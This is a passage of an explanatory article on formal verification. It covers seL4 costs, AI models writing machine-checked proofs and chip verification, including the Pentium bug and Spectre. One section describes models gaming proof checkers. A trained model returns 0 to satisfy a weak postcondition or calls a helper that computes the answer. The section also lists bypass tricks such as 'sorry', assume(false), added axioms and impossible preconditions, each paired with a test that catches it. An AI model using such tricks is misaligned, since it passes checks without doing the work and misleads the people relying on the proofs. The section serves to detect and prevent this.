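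A proof can be worth a high cost per line. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certifying software to a high security standard, which would come to $87 million for seL4 and would guarantee less than the proof does. Heiser thinks verification takes no more effort than developing other high-assurance software, but is worthwhile only for code that many systems reuse. The Chinese carmaker NIO, for example, has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024.

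Few programmers have written a machine-checked proof. Much of the recent work on the seL4 kernel has come from one company, Proofcraft, whose founders led the original verification. Even building a system on top of the finished kernel takes rare skills. Most successful teams so far have either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the creators' university.

A proof also has to change with the code. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes to seL4 cost:

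- Small optimisations that didn't alter the kernel's behaviour were cheap to verify again.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.
- Adding interrupts and Arm memory management took several months to design and write, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A new kind of reply token changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on.

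The number of lines changed is therefore a poor predictor of how much work it takes to repair the proof. Linux now accepts commits at such a rate that if even a small share were like the reply token change, they would overwhelm a proof team. But verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, and such fixes take up much of the maintenance of ordinary software.

Large new features can wait years for a proof. The designers of seL4's real-time version, which guarantees each task a share of processor time, published their work in 2018. Proofcraft finished the main proof of this version for RISC-V in 2026 and is still working on the one for 64-bit Arm. Proofs can also go out of date even when the code hasn't changed. Researchers had calculated the longest time any seL4 operation could take on older Arm processors, but Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings the analysis needs.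 The researchers have recently redone the analysis for RISC-V.

AI systems that write and repair proofs could reduce this effort. Engineers can also save effort by verifying only the parts on which safety depends. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. The kernel keeps the components apart, so engineers can verify each one separately, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can do this verification. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine. The driver may still fail, but the kernel stops it from damaging the rest of the system.

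## AI systems that write the proofs

Most of the work of verifying a program has been writing the proof, which can take specialists years. AI models can now do much of this work. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification. Models can also write proofs for existing code or repair proofs that have stopped working.

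### How the loop works

Most of these systems repeat the same few steps:

1. The model reads the specification and proposes code, along with whatever the proof needs, such as loop invariants or lemmas (smaller results that the main proof relies on).
2. A script rejects the attempt if it contains a known trick for skipping the proof.
3. The checker, such as Dafny or Lean, accepts the attempt or returns error messages.
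4. The model reads the errors and tries again, until the checker accepts or the budget runs out.

Suppose the code is the loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and the model proposes only part of the invariant, s = i(i + 1)/2. The checker confirms that every iteration preserves this, but it can't prove the postcondition, s = n(n + 1)/2. When the loop stops, i is at least n, but the invariant doesn't rule out i = n + 1. The error message points to the postcondition, so the model adds i ≤ n, and the checker accepts the proof.

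The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. In *Prediction* (2025), he argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 99.5%, and nobody has to read the failures. An AI code reviewer lacks this protection because its mistaken approvals look just like its correct ones.

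Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Fifty attempts also give the model 50 chances to hit on a gap in the specification or a bug in the checker, and the loop stops at the first attempt that passes, even if it passes only because of that gap or bug.

### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications and tests nine general-purpose models on those that passed quality checks. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. For most tasks, models had five attempts. A typical solution takes fewer than 100 lines.

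| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 27% |

The last column gives the benchmark's headline results, but any single model solved far fewer tasks. The Lean percentages exclude about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues scored separately.

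With Dafny and Verus, the solver does much of the proof, and the model mainly has to supply invariants and hints. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models learned Lean mostly from mathematics rather than programs. A person writing a Lean proof constantly sees what remains to be proved, while the models saw this only five times per task.

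Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it separates the unlimited integers in a specification from the fixed-size integers in Rust code. The model therefore has to prove that sums don't overflow, as in the midpoint function. Verus is also newer, so models have seen fewer examples of it. Some of the gap comes from the benchmark, because language models translated many of the specifications between languages and did so badly for some Verus tasks.

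The same researchers measured progress on an easier task, adding the missing proof hints to a finished Dafny program. The best model of June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of 782 programs. The paper reports a rise to 96% in just over a year, but that figure again combines several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%.

### More attempts and a library to search

Newer results for Lean are much higher, but not with the original method and step-by-step reasoning turned off. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, retested 423 of the Lean tasks. Under those conditions, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks in 2025.

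Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search mathlib, Lean's main library of proved results. Each search or submission counted against a fixed budget of calls to the model.

| Calls allowed per task | All 423 tasks | 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 32.3% |
| 30 | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 87.1% |

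The run with ten calls cost about $65 at list prices, or 26 cents per solved task, assuming the provider charges nothing for rereading earlier text. GPT-5.4 was not OpenAI's strongest model even then, so the low scores of 2025 reflected the test method as much as the models.

The 95% and the original 27% come from different sets of tasks. Yao left out most of the tasks that began as informal descriptions, because their specifications were less reliable. The remaining tasks are small and mostly self-contained, and Yao concludes that the field needs harder ones.

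One candidate is the set of 190 tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a thesis from the same research group. Tan built the tasks from an existing project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that Signal and other products use. In each task, the model has to prove one function correct, and in the largest it also has to prove 179 supporting results. Tan describes the first results on these tasks as weak.

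### Searching a tree of partial proofs

Of the 62 hardest tasks, GPT-5.4 solved more between its 20th and 30th calls than in its first 20. Yao suggests the model may keep extending its first approach for a long time before it tries a better one.

A system that uses tree search keeps several partial proofs and decides at each step which to extend. If a proof might work by induction or by splitting into cases, the system can try both, drop the one that stalls, and return to an earlier point if neither works. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, uses a trained network to score the branches.

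In Yao's version, one copy of the language model directs the search and others try to extend the proofs. With GPT-5.4 and a budget of 50 calls, this version solved 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 95.0% for the plain loop. Each new copy received the partial proof but not the record of earlier library searches, so it repeated many of them. The copies made 11.5 searches per submitted proof in the first round, while the plain loop made 5.3.

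Yao then let each new branch inherit the full history of the attempt it came from, which raised the score to 88.2%. On the hardest tasks, this version was slightly ahead of the plain loop after 20 calls (35.5% against 32.3%) but well behind after 50 (72.6% against 87.1%). Branching seems to help the model find a workable approach but then interrupt the long effort needed to finish the proof. Other tree searches may do better, but they now have to beat a simple loop given the same number of calls.

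### Training on the checker's verdicts

Dafny's checker can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that was rewarded. The checker can supply the reward automatically, so nobody has to grade the answers.

Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way. The model wrote eight solutions to each task, and the training method compared each solution's reward with the rest of its group:

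advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight solutions pass and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the passing solutions and less likely to produce the others. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

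Tan also gave a reward of 0.1 for code that compiled but failed verification. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but this may overstate the gain in skill. When Tan read a sample of the solutions, many were only a line or two long. For a task about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the answer be at least 0, so the model returned 0 every time. Another specification contained a helper function that computed the right answer, and the model just called that function.

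Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept 1,149, removing those whose specifications were unfaithful, were trivial or gave away the solution. The small model's average reward on the remaining tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

A larger, 30-billion-parameter model did better when it could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts. Passing on the first attempt scored 1 point, on the second 0.75, on the third 0.56 and on the fourth 0.42, with 0.5 deducted for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier. The share of unseen tasks the model solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7%, but that was the smaller model's final score.

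### How a model can pass without proving anything

The model that returned 0 broke no rules. Other tricks interfere with the proof itself:

| Trick | Why the checker accepts it | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing `sorry` in Lean or `assume(false)` in Verus | The first stands in for a missing proof, and anything follows from the second | Search the answer for these commands |
| Adding an axiom | Axioms need no proof | List the axioms that the proof uses and allow only approved ones |
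| Replacing the postcondition with "true" | Every program meets it | Compare the specification with the original |
| Adding a precondition that no input can meet | There are no cases left to prove | Make the same comparison |

An impossible assumption can be harder to spot when it is spread over several definitions. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives an example from a project to translate Rocq into Lean. Suppose the original text assumes that the real numbers exist and have the usual properties. A model could define the real numbers as an empty set and keep the assumption that they include 0 and 1. The definition contradicts the assumption, and any theorem follows from a contradiction, so the model could "prove" every translation correct. The project's grader therefore checks that models don't fill in definitions the original left open.

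Bursuc and colleagues ran automatic tests for known ways of cheating, then read five accepted solutions for each language and source of tasks. They found no further cheating, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so almost a quarter of the successes they inspected solved a different problem from the intended one. Testers can catch some of these cases simply by submitting a useless program, such as one that always returns 0, and seeing whether it passes. They can also run accepted programs on ordinary tests that the model has never seen.

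### Larger projects

Theorem Labs, a company that develops AI tools for verification, used a mixture of models to translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and to prove each translation equivalent to the original. The system imported the Lean versions into Rocq so that both versions could appear in the same proof. A program generated the specifications for these proofs from the Rocq text. For a data type, the specification required conversions in both directions, such that converting a value and then converting it back always returned the original.

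More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and no model succeeded when it had to handle more than nine dependencies at once. The company therefore let the models treat the earlier translations as already proved, so they only had to handle the new statement. The models completed 1,237 statements (97%) without human help. Of the remaining 39, six were difficult and held up the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

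Theorem Labs estimates that the work would have taken people 2.75 years, and claims a 350-fold saving. The 15 hours don't include the time its staff spent building the system. The 2.75-year estimate is also uncertain. The company says it applied a historical rate of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. At the same rate, the 6,000 lines of Rocq text would take 2.3 years, close to the company's figure, and the 25,000 lines of Lean would take about ten. The models clearly replaced a lot of expert labour, but the 350-fold figure is a rough guess, and it leaves out the cost of running models that wrote 8.5 million lines along the way.

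Category Labs applies AI-assisted verification to software in use, the C++ client of the Monad blockchain. According to the company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, it has worked since early 2025 on the parts of the client it considers riskiest. One is optimistic execution, in which the client runs transactions in parallel before it knows whether they conflict. The company has found both bugs and ways to make the client faster.

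A proof about C++ requires a mathematical account of what C++ code does. Category Labs uses BRiCk, a model of the language in Rocq that describes each piece of code by its weakest precondition, the least that must be true before the code runs for a given postcondition to hold afterward. For the line `x = x + 1` and the postcondition x ≤ 10, the weakest precondition is x ≤ 9. BRiCk builds on a logic that records which thread may use which part of memory, so people can prove facts about one thread without listing everything the others might do.

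Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the company as saying that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct a proof. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because a faulty line that a reviewer can overlook will block a proof of the intended property.

AI can also help maintain existing proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old SPARK proof about copying data safely between blocks of memory. The code was still correct, but the newest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, expected the repair to take several days by hand. An AI agent did it in about an hour with a few hints, and most of that time was spent running the prover. The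 agent then simplified the proof enough to cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. This was a favourable case, because the old code already contained much of the reasoning and Ochem knew that a proof existed.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the largest of these projects. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK, including cryptographic algorithms, the TLS 1.3 protocol that protects web traffic, and a client for the Matrix messaging system. A person supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. The prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, and supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand would have. The proofs did not catch several critical defects.

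The code has 77,700 lines, about nine times as many as the original seL4 kernel. But line counts are a poor comparison, because SPARK's proof obligations often concern run-time errors such as overflow, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does.

Cryptographers have begun to use AI for proofs about security as well as correctness. Succinct says in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work of formalising the mathematics behind a new design called VEIL. Succinct adds that experts often need ten times as long to write a machine-checked proof as to write it on paper.

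Verifying whole applications is not yet feasible. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean have announced Signal Shot, an open challenge to verify the Signal messaging service's protocol and app. An app contains far more than cryptography, and much of it has no published standard to serve as a specification.

### Will AI make verification mainstream?

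Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification common. He thinks most companies avoid it now because a proof would cost more than the bugs it would prevent. Skipping a $1 million proof makes sense if it would prevent only $100,000 of damage, but the proof would be worth buying if AI cut its cost to $10,000. AI also raises the demand for proofs, because people can't review all the code it writes. Kleppmann expects programmers to eventually ignore generated code, much as they now ignore the machine code compilers produce. He also expects habits to hold back adoption longer than technology does.

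Even if AI made proofs easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. Kleppmann acknowledges this, but says that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is often true, but Tan mentions an advanced mathematics project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team of experts spent a month just stating the key theorem in Lean. Once AI writes the proofs, even an easy specification may become the most laborious part of the work.

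It is also unclear how well the methods will work on large programs. Lean's developers say that turning code into proof obligations inside a proof assistant has not scaled so far, and that researchers using Rocq have had the same problem. More capable models may not solve this if the obligations become unmanageable. The lf-lean project got around a similar limit by dividing the work into small pieces, but engineers can't divide a tightly connected system such as seL4 as neatly.

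Companies that build AI provers still get their best results in mathematics, where problems usually come with a precise statement. Tan notes that Harmonic's system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős, writing all the proofs in Lean. For software, provers have far fewer existing proofs to learn from, and the specification often changes along with the code.

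When AI writes a proof, people still need to review what it proves. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a C implementation of part of a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin and designed to resist quantum computers. Language models wrote most of the proofs, under human guidance. Rocq checks that the code follows its specification and that the specification meets a stated security property. Reviewers can rely on Rocq to check the proofs, but they have to decide whether the definitions describe the intended scheme, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the theorem guarantees a useful level of security. The developer has written a tutorial to help people who have never used Rocq do this review.

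## Verifying chips

Every proof about software assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Chipmakers try to verify this before manufacture because a fault can't be removed from a finished chip, although software can sometimes work around it. Correcting the design, which the industry calls a respin, means paying for new masks (the stencils a factory uses to print the circuit) and waiting months for new chips.

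Circuits are better suited to automatic proof than most programs. A chip has a fixed number of registers and no recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the number of possible states is finite. But there are still far too many to list, and thousands of parts of the chip work at the same time.

### From design to silicon

Engineers describe a chip at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic between them, in a language such as Verilog. Software tools then turn this description into a layout that a factory can print. Each step can introduce errors, so each has its own checks:

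| Stage | Result | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document, sometimes with a model that can run programs | Review, test programs run on the model |
| RTL design | Registers and logic in Verilog | Simulation, property checking |
| Synthesis | A network of logic gates | Equivalence checking against the RTL |
| Layout | The position of every gate and wire | Equivalence checking again, signal timing, the factory's geometric rules |
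| First silicon | A small batch of chips | Real software |
| Production | Chips for sale | Electrical tests of each chip for manufacturing defects |

At the RTL stage, teams rely mainly on simulation. A simulator calculates the value of every register at each clock cycle, while a test bench supplies inputs and compares the results with a reference model. Engineers write some tests by hand and generate the rest by specifying which inputs are legal and letting a program choose among them at random. As in fuzzing, they measure coverage to see which parts of the design the tests have reached.

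Simulating a chip is far slower than running it. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock cycles a second would take about 35 days to simulate one second of a 3 GHz processor. Teams can run the design much faster on an emulator, a machine built from reprogrammable hardware, but they still see only a tiny fraction of what the chip will do in use.

### Comparing the gates with the RTL

An equivalence checker proves that the gates compute the same thing as the RTL. It usually begins by pairing each register in one version with its counterpart in the other. If all the pairs start with equal values, and equal inputs always give each pair equal next values, then by induction the two versions agree at every clock cycle.

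Suppose the RTL sets a register to a if s is 1, and to b otherwise. The synthesis tool builds this from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1:

NAND(NAND(s, a), NAND(NOT s, b))

The checker feeds the outputs of the RTL and the gates into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and uses a SAT solver to search for input values that make the XOR output 1. None exist, because both versions output a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. If the synthesis tool had left out the NOT, the solver could return s = 0, a = 0 and b = 1, for which the RTL gives 1 and the gates give 0.

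Equivalence checking works on very large chips because the registers divide the problem into many small comparisons. It doesn't need a separate specification, since the RTL serves as one. It gets harder when the synthesis tool moves logic across a register to reduce delays in the circuit, because the registers in the RTL and the gate-level design then no longer match up, and the checker has to compare behaviour over several cycles. Equivalence checking also can't find mistakes in the RTL, because it proves only that the gates behave as the RTL describes.

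### Every request gets a grant

Engineers use property checking to look for mistakes in the RTL. An engineer writes an assertion, which is a statement about signals over time, and a tool tries to prove it with bounded model checking, k-induction or IC3.

Suppose two blocks, A and B, share one memory port. In each clock cycle either can send a request, and a circuit called an arbiter grants at most one. A block that loses keeps requesting until it wins. We want every request from B to succeed within n cycles. In SystemVerilog, which extends Verilog with assertions, this is:

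`req_b |-> ##[0:n] gnt_b`

The arrow means "implies", and `##[0:n]` means "between 0 and n cycles later".

If the arbiter always gives A priority, the property fails for every n, because A can send a request in every cycle. For n = 3, the tool returns a run of four cycles in which both blocks request the port and the arbiter grants it to A each time.

A fairer arbiter has a one-bit register, `last`, which records the block that most recently used the port. When both blocks request the port, the one not recorded in `last` wins. The property now holds for n = 1, because if B loses, A uses the port, so `last` is A and B wins in the next cycle.

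To prove this, the tool can add a counter, w, for the number of cycles B has waited, and try to show that w never reaches 2. Simple induction fails because the solver can start from a state in which w is 1, `last` is B and both blocks are requesting. A then wins again, and w becomes 2. The arbiter can never reach that state, but the tool needs an invariant to exclude it, namely that if w is 1, then `last` is A. The invariant holds at the start because w is 0. The counter rises to 1 only when A beats B, which sets `last` to A. B then wins, and w returns to 0. A similar arbiter that takes eight blocks in turn would satisfy the property for n = 7.

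The proof assumes that B keeps requesting, so someone has to prove that B does, much as a programmer who calls a function has to prove its precondition. An assumption can also be too strong. If an engineer accidentally assumes that B never sends a request, the property holds trivially. Engineers therefore have the tool find an example run in which B requests the port and has to wait.

### The Pentium division bug

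In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium divided numbers much as people do long division, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it multiplied the remainder by 4, chose a digit, and subtracted that digit times the divisor. It chose the digit by looking up the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor in a table. Five entries that a division could reach held 0 when they should have held 2.

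Intel estimated that the division bug in its Pentium chip gave a wrong result for about one in 9 billion random divisions. A tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding the bug, which would have taken more than eight years in a simulator that ran 100 a second.

A proof needs only one invariant, which is that the absolute value of the remainder never exceeds two-thirds that of the divisor. Suppose the remainder is 0.65 times the divisor. Multiplying by 4 gives 2.6, and subtracting the correct digit, 2, leaves 0.6, which is within the limit. With the wrong digit, 0, the remainder stays at 2.6, and later digits cannot correct the error. Checking that every table entry preserves the invariant would have exposed all five errors without any test divisions.

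Intel at first offered replacement chips only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of criticism, it offered them to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Proving arithmetic correct seemed inexpensive by comparison. Intel built up a formal verification group, and its rival AMD had the division routine of its K5 processor proved correct with the theorem prover ACL2. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had used proof as the main check on the part of its Core i7 processor that executes instructions, and had dropped coverage-driven testing there.

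### How often a chip works the first time

Most chip projects still need at least one respin. The best-known figures come from a survey that the Wilson Research Group conducts every two years for Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools and so has an interest in showing that verification is hard. A project counts as a first-silicon success if it needs no respin before production.

| Survey | First-silicon success |
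|---|---|
| Previous 20 years | about 30% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The older figures are from Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, and the last two are from Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

The fall may be less steep than it looks. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the survey's organisers recruited people from industry lists, including the company's own training site, and then switched to a commercial sample provider. The figures for 2022 and 2024 are therefore not directly comparable.

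The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method. According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 320 of the 604 participants worked on the kinds of chip in the table, so 5% is about 16 people. Chance alone would move that figure by only two or three percentage points. But Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that more participants now work on processors and AI accelerators, and this change may explain some of the fall.

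Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, says Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another toolmaker, in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The share of projects behind schedule also rose, from 66% in the 2022 survey to 75% in 2024.

Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but participants in 2026 also named firmware, security, safety, power, clocking and timing. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, says the data don't establish a single cause of the decline. He suspects more failures now come from interactions between hardware and software, which can go wrong even when every block is correct and every formal property passes.

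Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* claims that timely use of formal methods could have avoided all the respins attributed to logic errors in the 2022 survey. This claim is too strong, because the survey listed changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications among the root causes of those errors, and a proof against the wrong specification wouldn't have helped. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins. This is weak evidence that the tools were responsible, since teams with the money and skill to use them may do better anyway.

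Verification takes up about half of project time. As of 2022, an average project had as many verification engineers as designers, according to SemiWiki, and the designers spent about half their time on verification. Some processor companies employed five verification engineers for each designer. The number of verification engineers had grown by about 145%, and the number of designers by 50%, since 2014 according to SemiWiki or since 2007 according to Semiconductor Engineering.

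Formal tools are hard to adopt. Synopsys' *Bridging The Gap A Practical Roadmap to Formal Verification for DV Engineers* (2025) says they require expertise in formal methods and writing assertions, and that engineers without support give up as designs become more complex.

### Proving a whole processor correct

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so anyone can design a processor for it. Many of these designs are public, and the official specification includes a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Researchers can therefore compare a real processor with a precise account of what it should do.

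In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) formally verified a small open-source core from Microsoft. CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which combine an address with permissions and a range of memory that the program may use. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. If each buffer has its own capability, a copy like the one in Heartbleed can't read past the buffer's end.

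The proof shows that the processor sends exactly the same sequence of reads and writes to memory as the Sail model does, when both start in the same state:

1. For each type of instruction, the registers change exactly as the Sail model requires.
2. Nothing that the specification describes changes between instructions.
3. By induction, the processor and the model agree after any number of instructions, so their requests to memory agree too.
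4. The processor never gets stuck, provided that memory answers within a fixed number of cycles.

Most of the individual proofs use k-induction, so they hold for runs of any length. The tool needed many invariants to complete them, and the researchers found almost all of these by hand, by studying failed proofs.

They also found around 30 bugs, nearly all in the parts that handle capabilities, and four of the bugs broke the rule against widening. One was an overflow, like the midpoint bug. To check that an access of w bytes stayed below the top of its range, t, the processor compared the address with t − w. When t was 0 and w was 4, the subtraction wrapped around to 4,294,967,292, so a program could reach memory outside its range.

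Another of the four bugs occurred only when a program jumped to an address outside its permitted range, memory was slow to respond, and an interrupt arrived before the response. The designers had left out a check they considered unnecessary, so the processor then saved the bad address in a capability, which could shift the range that the capability covered. Random tests seldom produce this combination of events. But Ploix and colleagues began verifying the design while it was still immature, and they expect that intensive simulation would have found some of the bugs.

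The researchers also applied the method to the original Ibex core, which engineers had already tested thoroughly, and found a bug in its memory protection. The core didn't always apply a new protection setting to the next instruction.

The proof has limits, even though CHERIoT-Ibex is a simple processor with no cache or branch predictor. Ploix and colleagues didn't prove the multiplication and division instructions correct, so a bug like the Pentium's could remain. They excluded debug mode, partly because the Sail model doesn't describe it, and they assumed without proof that the processor and the model agree at the start. They also switched off an optional set of instructions in which another group had found a bug. The proof also depends on a prototype compiler translating Sail into SystemVerilog correctly.

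An instruction-set model can be wrong too. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes a model written in Rocq. The specification says that a certain instruction must not write to a control register when its source is register x0, but the first version of the model performed the write. Proofs about the model remained valid, and only the official RISC-V tests exposed the error. The corrected model passes all 3,228 test cases for the instructions it covers.

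Researchers have also looked for bugs in larger RISC-V cores without trying to prove the cores correct. *SimFuzz* (2026) mutates programs that triggered earlier bugs, runs them on a simulated processor, and compares the results with a reference model. It found 17 bugs in processors and reference models, 14 of them new. Some were in both XiangShan, a high-performance core, and its reference simulator, and comparing those two can't reveal errors they share.

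*VSpector* (2026) avoids this problem by checking the RTL directly against the written specification. It extracts rules from the text, finds the code that should implement each one, and reviews possible violations before reporting them. It made 217 reports on XiangShan and another core, CVA6, and 68.2% were correct. The correct reports described 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them new. Developers have fixed 19 and confirmed 11 more.

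### AI-written assertions

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey use AI for chip verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9% describe it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods, so these figures don't show how many engineers use language models. The most common uses are debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage.

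Toolmakers also offer assistants that write RTL and assertions. Someone has to check that an assertion matches the intended requirement before an engineer can rely on it. For example, a model might turn "B gets the port within one cycle" into `req_b |-> ##1 gnt_b`. This requires a grant exactly one cycle later, so the property checker reports a failure when a correct arbiter grants a request immediately. An engineer then has to work out whether the design or the assertion is wrong.

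An assertion that passes can be worse if it merely describes a flaw in the design. For example, a model that reads the RTL of the unfair arbiter might write "B wins if A isn't requesting", which the checker would prove. Models should therefore derive assertions from the specification, not from the code under test.

FVEval, a benchmark that NVIDIA researchers and colleagues published in 2024, measures how well language models write assertions by using a formal tool to check whether a model's assertion is logically equivalent to an expert's. Models at the time got the syntax right much more often than the meaning. Newer models are much stronger, so those scores are a poor guide to current performance.

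Finding invariants is a safer use of AI, because the checker rejects false ones. An AI that found good invariants could do much of the work that Ploix and colleagues did by hand.

Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, could also prove properties of circuits. Someone would first have to translate the Verilog into Lean, and the proofs would then rely on the translator being correct, just as proofs about Microsoft's cryptographic code rely on Aeneas. Aristotle's results on Olympiad problems don't show how well it would handle a processor, where the proof may depend on hundreds of invariants specific to that design.

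### Leaks that the specification permits

A processor can follow its instruction-set specification exactly and still leak secrets. The specification states what result each instruction must produce. It doesn't state how long the instruction takes or what it leaves in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Spectre, a class of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited this gap in processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. It works on code such as this:

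```
if (i < length)
    y = B[64 * A[i]];
```

To save time, the processor predicts the result of the comparison and starts on the next line. The attacker first runs the code with valid values of i, which trains the processor to predict that i is valid, and then supplies an i far beyond the end of A, where a secret byte is stored. Suppose the secret is 5. The processor wrongly predicts that i is valid, reads the 5, and fetches B[320]. When the comparison finishes and shows the prediction was wrong, the processor discards y, as the specification requires, but the data from B[320] stays in the cache. The attacker then times reads from different parts of B and finds that B[320] is fast to read, which reveals that the secret is 5.

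Functional proofs can't detect such leaks, because every instruction gives the right result. Ploix and colleagues note that CHERIoT-Ibex has a similar flaw, which could in principle let an attacker use timing to learn a little about any word in memory. Another group found the flaw with VeriCHERI, a method that checks security properties directly.

Hardware–software contracts, which Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed in 2021, extend the specification to cover leakage. A contract states what an attacker may learn from each run of a program, such as the addresses it reads. Write C(p, s) for what the contract allows an attacker to learn when program p starts in state s, and H(p, s) for what an attacker can measure on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of states s and t:

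C(p, s) = C(p, t) implies H(p, s) = H(p, t).

In other words, if the contract makes two runs look the same, the processor must too.

Suppose the code above runs twice, with secrets 5 and 9. A strict contract allows the processor to leak only the addresses that the program reads when every guess is right. Since i is out of range, both runs skip the second line and look the same under this contract. But after a wrong guess the processor fetches B[320] in one run and B[576] in the other, so an attacker can tell the runs apart and the processor violates the contract. A looser contract also allows it to leak the addresses that it reads after a wrong guess. The two runs then look different under the contract, so the processor complies. Programmers then have to prevent the leak themselves, for example by adding an instruction that makes the processor wait for the comparison.

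A contract that lets a processor leak very little information makes secure programs easier to write, but it limits how much time the processor can save by guessing which instructions to run next. In 2022 Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues published Revizor, which runs random programs on real processors and looks for pairs of runs that reveal more than a contract allows. It rediscovered Spectre without being given a description of the attack. A year later, a tool called LeaVe proved that three small open-source RISC-V cores satisfied their contracts. These proofs cover only the measurements an attacker is assumed to make. If those include timing but not power consumption, a processor can satisfy its contract and still leak a secret through the power it draws.

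### Circuits added during manufacture

Most companies that design chips send the layout files to another company's factory. Someone who can alter the files in transit or at the factory could add a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. Proofs about the RTL would still be correct but would no longer apply to the manufactured chip.

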